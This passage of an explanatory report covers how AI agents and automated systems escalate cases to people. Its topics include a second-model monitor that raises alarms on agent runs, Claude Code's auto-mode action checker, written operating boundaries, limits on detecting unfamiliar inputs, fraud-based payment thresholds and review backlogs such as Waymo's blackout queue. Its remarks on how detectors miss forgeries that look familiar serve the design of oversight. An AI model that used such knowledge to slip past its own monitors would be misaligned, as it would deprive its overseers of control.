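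The same mathematics can stop a single agent run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, in which a second model estimates the run's chance of success after every step. The system divides the probability of seeing those estimates in a failed run by the probability of seeing them in a successful one, and raises an alarm when the ratio passes 1/α. With α at 5%, the threshold is 20, and at most 5% of successful runs trigger an alarm if the company knows both probabilities exactly. However, because the alarm depends on estimated success, this is a form of confidence-based routing, and it would let through an unfamiliar run that the second model gave a high chance of success.

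### Written boundaries

A company can avoid estimating how unfamiliar a situation is by defining in advance where and when the system may operate. Developers of automated vehicles do this with an operational design domain, a written description of the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, such as certain streets, speeds, weather and times of day. If snow is not on the list, a vehicle that encounters it should hand over to a person or stop somewhere safe, even if its software recognises every object around it with 99% confidence.

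The invoice company could write a similar list. The agent may pay an invoice if the supplier is in the register, the bank account hasn't changed, the invoice is in euros, one purchase order matches and the purchase doesn't renew automatically. Anything else goes to a clerk, who can see which condition failed. Reviewing first payments to new suppliers catches only one kind of novelty, but it costs €1,000 a month, compared with €13,600 for the statistical detector.

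The people who write a list of conditions can't foresee every event, and circumstances may change for many cases at once, as they did for Waymo's robotaxis during a San Francisco blackout. Software must also be able to check each condition. It can compare bank account numbers exactly, but someone has to read the contract to find out whether a purchase renews automatically. If the agent reads it, that check depends on the model again.

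For agents, the list of permitted tools is part of the boundary. IMDA calls the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow its "action-space". The boundary is tight if the only tool is a form for paying registered suppliers, but very loose if the agent controls a computer and a browser, because it can do almost anything a person could do with them. The company would then also have to restrict which websites and accounts the agent can use.

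### Whether a detector is independent of confidence

A lookup in the supplier register is a context-independent trigger because its result does not depend on the model's confidence. Perplexity and entropy measure the model's uncertainty, so they are not context-independent. The kill-switch that Aldridge and Krawciw recommend is not context-independent either, because its internal signals also measure confidence.

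It is harder to say whether energy is independent of confidence. Logits of 7 and 1 give a confidence of 99.8%, while two logits of 6.31 give 50%, yet the energy is about −7 for both, so a rule based on energy would treat them alike. The Mahalanobis distance also ignores confidence, because its formula doesn't contain it. But the network computes its logits from the same features that the distance uses, so errors in those features can affect both detectors as well as the confidence. For example, a forged invoice whose features match those of genuine ones will produce both a high confidence and a short distance.

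The most serious problem for detectors of unfamiliar situations is a new case that looks familiar. Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar picture only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, because training had never required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats. In a larger test with four networks, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which no real detector could do. Even that classifier couldn't fully separate the two in the harder collections. Using only the most useful features improved the distance method by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best choice for one kind of unfamiliar picture made detection worse for others.

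A separate detector that examines the raw invoice avoids some of this because it doesn't inherit the agent's features. But it can't detect a change that doesn't appear in the invoice. Suppose a long-standing supplier becomes insolvent and the company must now pay an administrator. The next invoice may look exactly like the last hundred, and only a check against outside records, such as an insolvency register, would reveal the change.

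### What a detector can learn

Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that, in general, no algorithm can learn from familiar cases alone to recognise every kind of new case. By their definition, an algorithm succeeds if, as it sees more examples, its error approaches the lowest that any available rule could achieve, whatever the familiar and new cases are.

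Their first proof concerns cases that could be either familiar or new. Let α be the share of new cases, R_in a rule's error rate on familiar cases and R_out its error rate on new ones. Its overall error is (1 − α) × R_in + α × R_out, which is a straight line in α. The training examples contain no information about α, so the algorithm has to produce a rule that works for every value. That is possible only if the lowest achievable error is also a straight line:

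lowest overall error = (1 − α) × lowest R_in + α × lowest R_out.

The right-hand side is zero, because a rule that passes everything makes no errors on familiar cases and a rule that escalates everything makes none on new ones. But if a one-line invoice for "consulting" could be either familiar or new, any rule will get some of these invoices wrong, whether it passes or escalates them. The left-hand side is then above zero for any α between 0 and 1, so the condition fails, and more training examples can't change that.

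Removing the overlap doesn't always make detection learnable. If there are infinitely many possible cases, a finite set of examples may not show where the familiar ones end. Fang and colleagues proved that detection can then be unlearnable for any family of rules with a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that is finite for most ordinary neural networks. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the impossibility results to detectors that only rank cases by strangeness, so doing without a threshold doesn't avoid the problem.

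The proofs rule out a universal detector, but not one for a limited purpose. For example, detection is learnable when new pictures differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) add more such conditions in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues by showing that detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap and the algorithm can use as many examples as it needs. However, detection becomes possible if every unfamiliar case lies more than a known distance τ from all the familiar ones. If the familiar cases also lie within a region of limited size, the company can calculate in advance how many examples it needs.

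Their procedure for this situation accepts a case only where no new case could lie, so it passes invoices within τ of a past one and escalates the rest. At first it escalates nearly everything. It escalates less as the clerks approve more invoices and the company adds them to the familiar set, but it still never passes a new case. That guarantee depends on τ being right, and a forger who copies a genuine invoice closely enough can get within any practical τ.

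A company can also limit the number of possible inputs. For the standard networks that Fang and colleagues studied, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the set of possible inputs is finite. If, for example, the company reduces each invoice to whether the supplier is known, one of four currencies and one of five document types, only 40 combinations exist, and software can escalate any that hasn't appeared before. But a genuine invoice and a forged one may share all three values, which brings the overlap back. Adding fields makes such matches rarer but multiplies the combinations, so more ordinary invoices will go to a clerk because their combination is new.

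## Thresholds that tighten when risk rises

A detector of unfamiliar invoices may miss a wave of forgeries that look ordinary. If a fraud ring raises the share of wrong invoices from 1% to 3%, a monetary limit that made sense at the old rate is now too high. A company can respond with a dynamic threshold, which moves when a measure of risk changes.

### Four choices

To set up a dynamic threshold, a company chooses a signal, such as the number of forgeries it confirms in a week. It then decides how far the threshold should move, how quickly, and what has to happen before it moves back. The invoice company might lower its monetary limit from €2,500 to €1,000 on the day it confirms a fifth forgery in one week, then restore the old limit after four weeks without another forgery.

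The break-even amount falls from €2,500 to €833 when the error rate rises from 1% to 3%, which gives a starting point for how far to lower the limit. In the running example, a limit of either €833 or €1,000 adds the 900 invoices of €2,000 to the monthly reviews. If reviewers catch every error, each of those reviews prevents an expected loss of €60 at a 3% error rate, and tightening saves a net €31,500 a month. If the error rate is still 1%, each review prevents an expected loss of €20, and tightening loses a net €4,500 a month.

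An instruction to "lower the threshold" is ambiguous, because lowering a monetary limit sends more payments to a clerk, while lowering a confidence threshold sends fewer. During a fraud wave, a manager who gives this instruction could get the opposite of what they intended, so asking to "tighten" the threshold is clearer.

A company that fully trusts its agent's confidence doesn't need to move the confidence threshold. The expected-cost rule sets it at 1 − c/L, which doesn't depend on the fraud rate. When more invoices are wrong, a calibrated agent becomes less confident and escalates more of them. The threshold has to rise only if the agent's confidence still reflects the old error rate.

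If the new forgeries resemble the old ones and only their number has grown, the company can calculate the new threshold. The odds that an invoice is wrong (the chance that it is wrong divided by the chance that it is right) rise by the factor

(0.03 / 0.97) / (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 3.06.

For a €2,000 invoice, the rule allows a 1.25% chance of error, or odds of about 0.0127. Dividing the odds by 3.06 gives 0.0041, so the agent must now state a confidence of at least 99.59%, up from 98.75%.

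| | 1% of invoices wrong | 3% of invoices wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Monetary limit | €2,500 | €833 |
| Stated confidence needed for a €200 invoice | 87.5% | 95.5% |
| Stated confidence needed for a €2,000 invoice | 98.75% | 99.59% |

The calculation doesn't work for forgeries designed to earn high confidence, though a lower monetary limit still covers them if they are large enough.

### The European rules for card payments

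Article 18 of the European Commission regulation on customer authentication lets a payment provider skip the identity check for low-risk online payments, up to a limit that depends on the provider's own fraud rate. This exemption covers larger payments than the fixed €30 exemption in Article 16.

| Largest payment the provider may exempt | Highest permitted fraud rate for cards | Highest permitted fraud rate for credit transfers |
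|---|---|---|
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |

Even with a low fraud rate, the provider has to analyse each payment in real time and give it a risk score, using the customer's past spending among other things. It must not exempt the payment if it finds unusual spending or behaviour, an unusual device, malware, a known fraud pattern, an abnormal location for the payer or a high-risk location for the payee. The fraud rate, which sets the maximum amount, changes slowly, but the real-time analysis can react to an attack the same day.

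Article 19 defines the fraud rate as the value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments over 90 days, divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type. Recovered money still counts as fraud, and the calculation covers authenticated and exempt payments together. According to the European Banking Authority's official answer *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)*, a provider has one rate for all its remote card payments, not one for each size band. A provider with a rate of 0.10% may exempt card payments only up to €100, even if all its fraud occurs on payments above €500.

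Under Article 20, a provider that exceeds a permitted rate must tell its national authority immediately and describe how it plans to bring the rate down. After two consecutive quarters above the permitted rate, it must stop using the exemption in that size band. It can start again after one quarter at or below the rate, once it has notified the authority and supplied the evidence.

Suppose a provider handles €100 million of remote card payments each quarter and exempts low-risk payments of up to €250.

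| Quarter | Fraudulent payments | Fraud rate | Largest payment it may exempt after the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €50,000 | 0.05% | €250 |
| 2 | €80,000 | 0.08% | €250, but it must report the excess |
| 3 | €90,000 | 0.09% | €100 |
| 4 | €70,000 | 0.07% | €100 |
| 5 | €60,000 | 0.06% | €250, once it has supplied the evidence |

If the fraud began on the first day of the second quarter, the provider could keep exempting payments between €100 and €250 for six months. It then needs only one good quarter to regain the exemption. The rule can therefore loosen faster than it tightens, and a cautious designer would probably want the reverse.

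The delay protects small providers from bad luck. The average fraudulent card payment in 2024 was €76, according to the EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. Suppose a provider has €10 million of remote card payments a quarter and a true fraud rate of 0.055%, just under the 0.06% limit. If every fraudulent payment is for €76, it can expect about 72 of them a quarter, and 79 would put it over the limit. Chance alone would put it over about 24% of the time in a single quarter, but only about 6% of the time in two consecutive quarters. For a provider ten times as large with the same fraud rate, chance would cause even one quarter over the limit less than 1% of the time, so the delay is harder to justify.

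The exemption is optional, so a provider that sees fraud rising can authenticate more payments immediately, without waiting for the second bad quarter. It has a financial reason to do so, because it is liable for unauthorised payments that it chose not to authenticate.

The payer completes the extra checks, not a reviewer at the bank, so tightening the threshold doesn't create a queue of cases for staff. A thief with a stolen card number should fail the check, but a customer whom a fraudster has talked into paying will pass it. Manipulation of the payer made up 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, up from 65% the year before, but only about 9% of remote card fraud. The European design therefore suits card fraud much better than transfer fraud, where a second person might notice a problem that the victim misses.

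### What the fraud data show

The EBA and ECB put total payment fraud in the European Economic Area (EEA) at €4.2 billion in 2024, up 17% from 2023. Fraud made up about 0.002% of the value of all payments, but 0.091% of the value of remote card payments. A provider with a fraud rate of 0.091% could exempt card payments only up to €100.

Card payments within the EEA had twice the fraud rate when they were made without authentication. The two groups contain different kinds of payments, so this doesn't show that authentication halves fraud. The unauthenticated group includes contactless purchases in shops, where fraud is close to zero, and payments that merchants initiate under an earlier agreement, where the fraud rate was between 0.12% and 0.15% in 2024.

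Payments that providers exempted from authentication after a risk analysis made up 29% of unauthenticated remote card payments in 2024. Their fraud rate was about 0.09% in the first half of the year and 0.08% in the second, slightly lower than the 0.10% and 0.11% for payments under the fixed exemption for small amounts. Risk analysis may explain some of that difference, but the two groups also differ in payment size.

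Even these figures don't show how much authentication would have reduced fraud. Providers exempt the payments they consider safest, which lowers the fraud rate among exempt payments, but fraudsters look for payments likely to be exempt, which raises it. In a press release on the report, the EBA (2025) described new types of fraud that often target exempt payments.

Directly comparing the fraud rates of authenticated and exempt payments can be misleading. Among credit transfers, authenticated ones had the higher fraud rate, which the EBA and ECB attribute to providers authenticating the larger and riskier transfers. Many exempt transfers are between a customer's own accounts or go through secure corporate systems, which offer fraudsters less opportunity. A provider could better estimate the effect of authentication on fraud by authenticating a random tenth of the payments that qualify for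 exemption and comparing their fraud rate with that of the rest.

The data also can't show whether the dynamic part of the rule works. They are totals for countries and the whole area, so they don't show what happens to fraud when a single provider loses its exemption.

### The new Payment Services Regulation

The EU is replacing the law behind these rules. *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), an article in the trade publication The Paypers, reports that the Council adopted its position on the new Payment Services Regulation in October 2026 and that a parliamentary committee has since approved it by 45 votes to two. The full Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026. If the regulation appears in the Official Journal between mid-January and the end of March 2027, its main fraud rules will start to apply between November 2028 and January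 2029.

The three fraud rates may change. The Council of the EU's *Provisional Agreement Resulting from Interinstitutional Negotiations* (2026) gives the EBA one year from the regulation's entry into force to draft new conditions for low-risk payments and new criteria for calculating fraud rates. Under the agreement, providers may still authenticate any payment that qualifies for an exemption.

The text is similarly cautious about a customer's own spending limit. It requires authentication to raise the limit online, but doesn't mention lowering it. A thief who gets into an account would then have to pass the check before raising the limit.

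### A threshold that adjusts after every case

A fraud rate over 90 days reacts slowly. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposed a method that adjusts after every case. A company could adapt it to invoices using conformal p-values. For each new invoice, software calculates one p-value for "pay" and one for "hold". Each measures how unusual the invoice would be, compared with past ones, if that answer were right. The software keeps every answer whose p-value is above a level α_t. If exactly one answer remains, the agent acts on it. Otherwise, a clerk decides.

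A miss occurs when the software has discarded the right answer. The company chooses a target miss rate α and updates the level after each invoice:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how strongly the level reacts. A lower level makes the software discard fewer answers, so it is more likely to keep both answers and send the invoice to a clerk. Suppose the target and the starting level are both 1%, and γ is 0.005.

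| Invoice | Result | Calculation | New level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Miss | 1% + 0.005 × (1% − 100%) | 0.505% |
| 2 | No miss | 0.505% + 0.005 × (1% − 0%) | 0.51% |
| 3 | Miss | 0.51% + 0.005 × (1% − 100%) | 0.015% |

If the company compares each invoice with 1,000 past ones, no p-value can be below about 0.1%. At a level of 0.015%, the software therefore always keeps both answers, and clerks see the next 17 invoices regardless of the agent's confidence. Each invoice without a miss raises the level by 0.005 percentage points, so undoing one miss takes 99 such invoices. Unlike the European rule, this method tightens quickly and loosens slowly.

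Gibbs and Candès proved that, over T cases, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

[max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] / (γ × T),

where α₁ is the starting level. This holds however the cases change, even if a fraudster chooses each one after seeing how the system handled the last. With the numbers above, the limit is 199/T. After 10,000 invoices it is about two percentage points, so the miss rate could still be 3%. Raising γ to 0.05 cuts the gap to about 0.2 points, but a single miss would then send about 80 invoices in a row to clerks.

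The guarantee applies to the average over all invoices, not to any particular group. A €20,000 error counts the same as a €200 one, so the company could meet its 1% target while getting every large invoice wrong, and would still need a monetary limit. The p-values may also depend on the agent's confidence. If they do, a confident enough agent can still act alone unless the level is extremely low.

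The method also needs to know whether each decision was right before it handles the next one. That was easy in one of Gibbs and Candès' tests, which predicted share price volatility, because the actual volatility was known the next day. The invoice company might not discover a forgery for two months, by which time the agent has handled 20,000 more invoices. If nobody ever discovers it, the software records a success and raises the level slightly. The company could run the updates only on a random sample that clerks check the same day, but the guarantee would then cover only the sample.

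### Limits that loosen with a record

A company can also start with a strict threshold and relax it as evidence builds up. In a Utah pilot that began in October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. As Becker's Hospital Review describes in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, the physician reviews decisions after they are made, and after that reviews only a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

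Only the first stage is escalation, because in the later stages the patient has the prescription before the physician sees it. If physicians find no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the usual 95% upper limit on the mistake rate is 3%, and if they find none in the first 500, it is 0.6%. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 100 cases and a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 500. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, but much less so for drugs with dangerous interactions.

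Anyone can verify a count of patients, but the count doesn't depend on how well the system has performed. If the count alone decided, a system that made ten mistakes in its first 100 cases would move to the next stage as soon as one that made none. A company could instead require 100 cases in a row without a serious correction. A system that makes serious mistakes in 1% of cases would meet that requirement after about 170 cases on average, while one that makes them in 5% would need about 3,400. The company would also need a rule for returning to an earlier stage, for example after an update to the model.

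### Limits that change by the clock

US stock exchanges have a threshold that loosens at a set time each day. Under their Limit Up-Limit Down plan, a large company's shares can't normally trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, if that price is above $3. From 3.35 pm until the market closes at 4 pm, the band doubles to 10%. Until a change in 2020, bands also doubled after the market opened, and the doubling before the close also applied to smaller companies' shares above $3. If the best quoted price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in the shares for five minutes, rather than requiring someone to approve individual trades.

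Share prices move more around the close for ordinary reasons, so a narrow band would interrupt normal trading. The invoice company might also need a higher daily cap in December, when suppliers send more bills before the end of the year. Higher volume doesn't necessarily mean higher risk, and a company that tightens its limits whenever volume rises will mostly review legitimate payments. But fraudsters also know when companies are busy, so the company should raise only the cap that would otherwise stop ordinary work and leave the limit on single payments unchanged.

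The price bands also show that limits based on recent behaviour can miss a series of small changes. A share that falls by 4% every five minutes stays within the 5% band but loses about 22% in half an hour. The same could happen if the invoice company allowed each bill to be up to 1.5 times the supplier's previous one. A supplier who started at €200 could exceed €2,000 within six more invoices without triggering a review. Adding a fixed ceiling to the moving one prevents this.

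### Signals that lag

The main objection to dynamic thresholds is that the signal may arrive too late. Suppose a fraud wave lasts two months and the company recognises it only after three, missing about €63,000 in savings from additional reviews. If it then tightens the threshold for three months, it also wastes €13,500, because the error rate is already back to 1%. For short waves, a fixed limit that is slightly too strict may cost less than a dynamic one that always reacts late.

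Official fraud data have similar delays. The EBA and ECB note that providers report losses for the period in which they record them, which may not be when the fraud happened, and that later corrections to fraud data are common.

Faster signals exist but are less reliable. The invoice company could count requests to change bank details, which may rise before any forged bill is paid, but they also rise when a large bank closes branches. Or it could track errors only in its €20,000 invoices, where fraud causes the largest losses. With 100 of those a month and one expected error, three or more errors occur by chance in about 8% of months, so an alarm set at three would go off about once a year with no change in risk. The European combination of a slow fraud rate and a fast check on each payment is a reasonable compromise because it doesn't rely on either one alone.

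Tightening a threshold can also distort the measurement that triggered it. A European provider that loses its exemption for payments above €100 authenticates more of them, so its fraud rate may fall and it can qualify for the exemption again, even though fraudsters are as active as before. Article 21 of the European Commission regulation requires providers to record fraud separately for authenticated payments and for each exemption, which should help an authority notice when this happens.

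### Who declares a risky period

The agent shouldn't decide when a period is risky, because the trigger would then depend on its own judgement. The people who could decide instead may have conflicting incentives. A manager with a long review queue has a reason to play down a fraud wave, and a payment provider may lose sales if it authenticates more customers. The European rules let the provider calculate its own fraud rates but require an audit of its methods and reported rates at least once a year. An outside auditor must do the audit in the first year and at least every three years after that.

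The person who declares a risky period doesn't need to be certain. If the error rate is either 1% or 3%, tightening loses €4,500 a month at 1% and saves €31,500 at 3%, so it is worthwhile on average if the chance of the higher rate is above 12.5%. That threshold depends heavily on how many errors the reviewers catch. If they catch only half, tightening loses €13,500 at 1% and saves €4,500 at 3%, so the chance would have to be above 75%.

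These figures support letting any clerk tighten the limit when the reviewers are good, especially if a second person confirms the change within a few days. But attackers can exploit a trigger that is easy to set off. Someone who sends five crude forgeries in a week could make the company review 900 more invoices a month, perhaps to hide a better forgery among them or to delay payments to a competitor. The company can make this harder by counting only forgeries that would have passed its ordinary checks.

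### Warnings that never end

Warnings tend to stay in place because whoever lifts one takes the blame if fraud returns the next day, while the extra work of keeping it is spread over many small reviews. The colour-coded terrorism alert that the United States introduced in 2002 never fell below yellow, the middle of its five levels, before the government replaced it in 2011 with alerts that carry an end date.

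An unnecessary warning would cost the invoice company €54,000 a year. It can avoid most of this by making the lower limit expire after a month unless someone renews it with fresh evidence. A fraudster who learns the fixed expiry date can wait until it passes, but the company can keep the date private or continue to review a random sample afterwards.

The additional reviews provide the evidence for that decision. If the company reviews all 900 of its €2,000 invoices for a month and catches every error, it should find about nine if the error rate is back to 1% and about 27 if it is still 3%. That difference is usually large enough for one month of reviews to settle the question. The company should use the share of reviewed invoices that are wrong rather than the total number of errors, which rises whenever clerks review more invoices. It also shouldn't rely on money lost, which falls while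 the reviews are working and may rise again as soon as they stop.

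## When more cases are escalated than people can review

An escalation rule protects a company only if someone is free to review the cases. The invoice company normally has about five invoices of €20,000 a day to review. If it lowers its limit to €1,000 during a fraud wave, it has 50, and a clerk who can review 20 a day falls 30 further behind each day. A backlog can grow much faster when one event affects hundreds of machines at once, as a blackout did to San Francisco's robotaxis.

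### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the car also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

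Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing with its state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal and the assistants took longer to answer, so some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

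During those 11 hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside assistance. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo cautioned that not all the stops happened at dark traffic lights. Some may have been caused by other drivers' erratic behaviour, heavier traffic or routine road conditions. The total is therefore an upper limit on the stops the confirmation rule caused, and the filing doesn't break them down by cause.

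SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. At 5:46 pm, nine minutes before the suspension, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold, as The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March.

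Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and didn't look like a fault in the cars' software. The company couldn't help so many cars at once. He argued that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars had trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Waymo told the hearing that it hadn't cancelled trips immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. That was reasonable, but Waymo could have finished the trips in progress and still stopped accepting new riders at 5 pm.

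The filing links the requests to the cars' uncertainty, so the confirmation rule may depend partly on confidence. The queue would have been at least as long if every car had requested confirmation at every dark light, regardless of confidence.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose a small robotaxi company has four remote assistants who can each answer 12 requests an hour, or 48 between them. If 90 requests arrive every hour, the backlog grows by 42 an hour. After three hours, 126 cars are waiting, and a new request will take more than two and a half hours to reach the front of the queue. If requests then fall back to a normal level of 40 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only eight an hour and takes almost 16 hours to clear.

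Waits become long even before the assistants are overloaded, because requests don't arrive at regular intervals. In the standard model of such a queue, requests arrive independently at an average rate of λ an hour and the time each one takes varies at random. The average wait in hours is then

C / (48 − λ),

where C is the chance that all four assistants are busy.

| Requests an hour | Chance that all four assistants are busy | Average wait |
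|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32% | 1 minute |
| 40 | 66% | 5 minutes |
| 45 | 87% | 17 minutes |
| 47 | 95% | 57 minutes |

At 40 requests an hour, cutting the staff to three assistants would make the queue grow without limit, because three can clear only 36 an hour. This is true even though the current staff are idle for a sixth of the time.

The model also assumes that cars send requests independently of one another. Suppose the company has 800 cars, each with a 5% chance of sending a request in any given hour. The average is 40 requests an hour, and if they are independent, more than 60 arrive in only about one hour in 1,000. A blackout that raises each car's chance to just over 11% brings the average to 90, and the assistants fall behind even though nearly nine cars in ten send no request. A company that plans its staffing from ordinary days will badly underestimate how often it will be overwhelmed.

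The shared cause can also be inside the system. Gioino (2026) reports that on 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze at the same time in Wuhan, trapping passengers for up to two hours. The police suspected a system failure. A company could prepare for a blackout by studying the power grid, but a fault in its own software may stop every car even when outside conditions are normal.

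Keeping enough staff for the worst hour is expensive, since most of them would have nothing to do on other days. Missy Cummings, director of the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, nevertheless wants the US government to make sure robotaxi companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). A company could reduce the cost by training other employees to help in an emergency, but it would still have to reach them quickly. In San Francisco, less than an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension.

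### Escalating less when risk is high

Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information about the dark lights, so they request confirmation less often. It also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark lights. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the outage, Waymo explained that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new and was adapting them to a larger fleet. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage.

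This seems to contradict the advice to tighten thresholds when risk rises. A version of the expected-cost rule that includes the cost of waiting shows when each is right. As before, e × q × L is the expected loss that a review prevents, and c is what the review costs. If a case waits w hours and each hour of delay costs d, escalating is worthwhile when

e × q × L > c + w × d.

Higher risk makes each review more valuable, but if many cases become risky at once, the queue lengthens and the delay does more harm. In a fraud wave with an error rate of 3%, a review that catches every error saves an average of €35 on a €2,000 invoice, after subtracting the cost of the review. If late payment costs €1 a day, the review is still worthwhile after a month's wait. A car waiting in the middle of an intersection for a remote check can do serious harm in a few minutes, so the harm from a long queue quickly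 outweighs the benefit of the check.

Whether to tighten or loosen a trigger also depends on how much a reviewer can learn from each case. Once Waymo knows that a district has no power, it knows why the lights there are dark, and hundreds of confirmations add little. The invoice company may know that a fraud ring is active, but it still doesn't know which invoices are forged, so a clerk has to examine each one. It therefore makes sense to tighten the trigger for the invoices, as long as the company has enough clerks, and to loosen it for the dark lights.

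Loosening a trigger also has risks. According to Waymo's post, police had to direct traffic by hand at some intersections during the outage, and a car that treats such an intersection as a four-way stop could drive against an officer's signals. In a region marked as blacked out, cars should therefore skip only the questions that the blackout answers, and a car that detects someone directing traffic should still be able to ask for help. The company also needs to remove the mark when the power returns.

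If the cars can neither manage alone nor get help in time, the company's remaining choice is to stop offering rides. Waymo did this twice in November 2026. It first paused service after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The following week, it announced a pause in the Bay Area before the storms arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). The second pause is closer to what Koopman recommended. Pausing early costs the company fares and leaves some people without a ride, but it takes the cars off the road before any of them needs help.

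### One decision for many cases

Marking a blackout region lets one person's decision replace many separate ones. The invoice company could do the same when many escalations have a single cause. Suppose two banks merge and 300 suppliers get new account numbers in the same month. The agent escalates all 300 invoices because the bank details have changed, and reviewing them one by one costs €7,500. A clerk could instead confirm the merger with the bank, obtain its official list of old and new account numbers, and let software release every invoice that matches the list.

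The disadvantage of making one decision for the whole group is that a single mistake affects every case. If a clerk makes the wrong decision about 1% of the time, 300 separate reviews produce about three mistakes, and hardly ever more than ten. One group decision also produces three mistakes on average, but it has a 1% chance of getting all 300 cases wrong. A fraudster also needs to deceive only one person once to get a whole false list accepted.

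The company can take much more care over a group decision than over a single review, because it still saves €6,500 even if two people each spend €500 of staff time on the decision. They should set a maximum total and an expiry date, and state which invoices the decision covers so that an invoice with a different problem, such as a missing purchase order, still goes to a clerk.

### Which case to review first

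In a first-come, first-served queue, a car parked at the kerb has the same priority as one in front of a fire station. A better order accounts for the cost of delay and the length of the review. If the cost per minute of delay stays constant for each case, total delay costs are lowest when reviewers divide that cost by the review time and start with the case that has the highest result. Suppose one request costs €10 for each minute of delay and takes five minutes to answer, while another costs €3 a minute and takes one minute. The results are 2 and 3, so the shorter request should go first. This delays the longer request by one minute, which costs €10. The reverse order would delay the shorter request by five minutes, which would cost €15.

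Cars complicate this because they can block one another. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so Waymo may have needed to free particular cars first. He speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have made delays spiral beyond what the shortage of assistants alone would cause. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems.

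Triage works only if the company knows which cases are urgent. On the night of the blackout, city staff were calling with some of that information, but they were put on hold. Reports from emergency services need a separate line with its own staff, because they are most useful when the ordinary queue is longest.

Reviewing cases strictly by priority can also leave minor ones waiting indefinitely. If the invoice company always reviews its largest invoices first, a small supplier may go unpaid for weeks during a fraud wave. The company can prevent this by moving an invoice up the queue as its due date approaches.

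### What the system does while it waits

A safe default is what a system does while it waits for a person, or when it can't reach one. For a payment, the usual default is to hold the money. If each day of delay costs €5, holding a €20,000 invoice for up to 40 days costs no more than the €200 expected loss from paying it without review. But holding payroll may cause employees to miss their rent, and holding an insurance premium may cause the policy to lapse. For these payments, the company needs a second reviewer it can reach before the deadline.

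IMDA recommends denying an action by default when supervisors are unreachable, or when an agent attempts something new for which the company has no approval policy. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar default in its auto mode, where a second model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks a person. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, it ends the process, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Ending a process is usually safe when an agent is editing text files, but it could leave a database half changed.

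A car that pulls over on a quiet street can safely wait an hour for help, but one that stops in a live lane or an intersection endangers and delays other people. In Wuhan, the suspected failure set off safety stops that blocked roads and left some passengers stranded on an expressway, according to Caixin Global (2026). There were minor collisions, but the police reported no injuries.

Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, has argued for four years that the industry's standard definitions should set a minimum for what counts as a safe state. In his view, a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe state while it waits for help belongs to level 4, which requires no human to take over. A car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs to level 3, which requires a human ready to step in. Under that test, a company could not count such a pause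 as a safe default.

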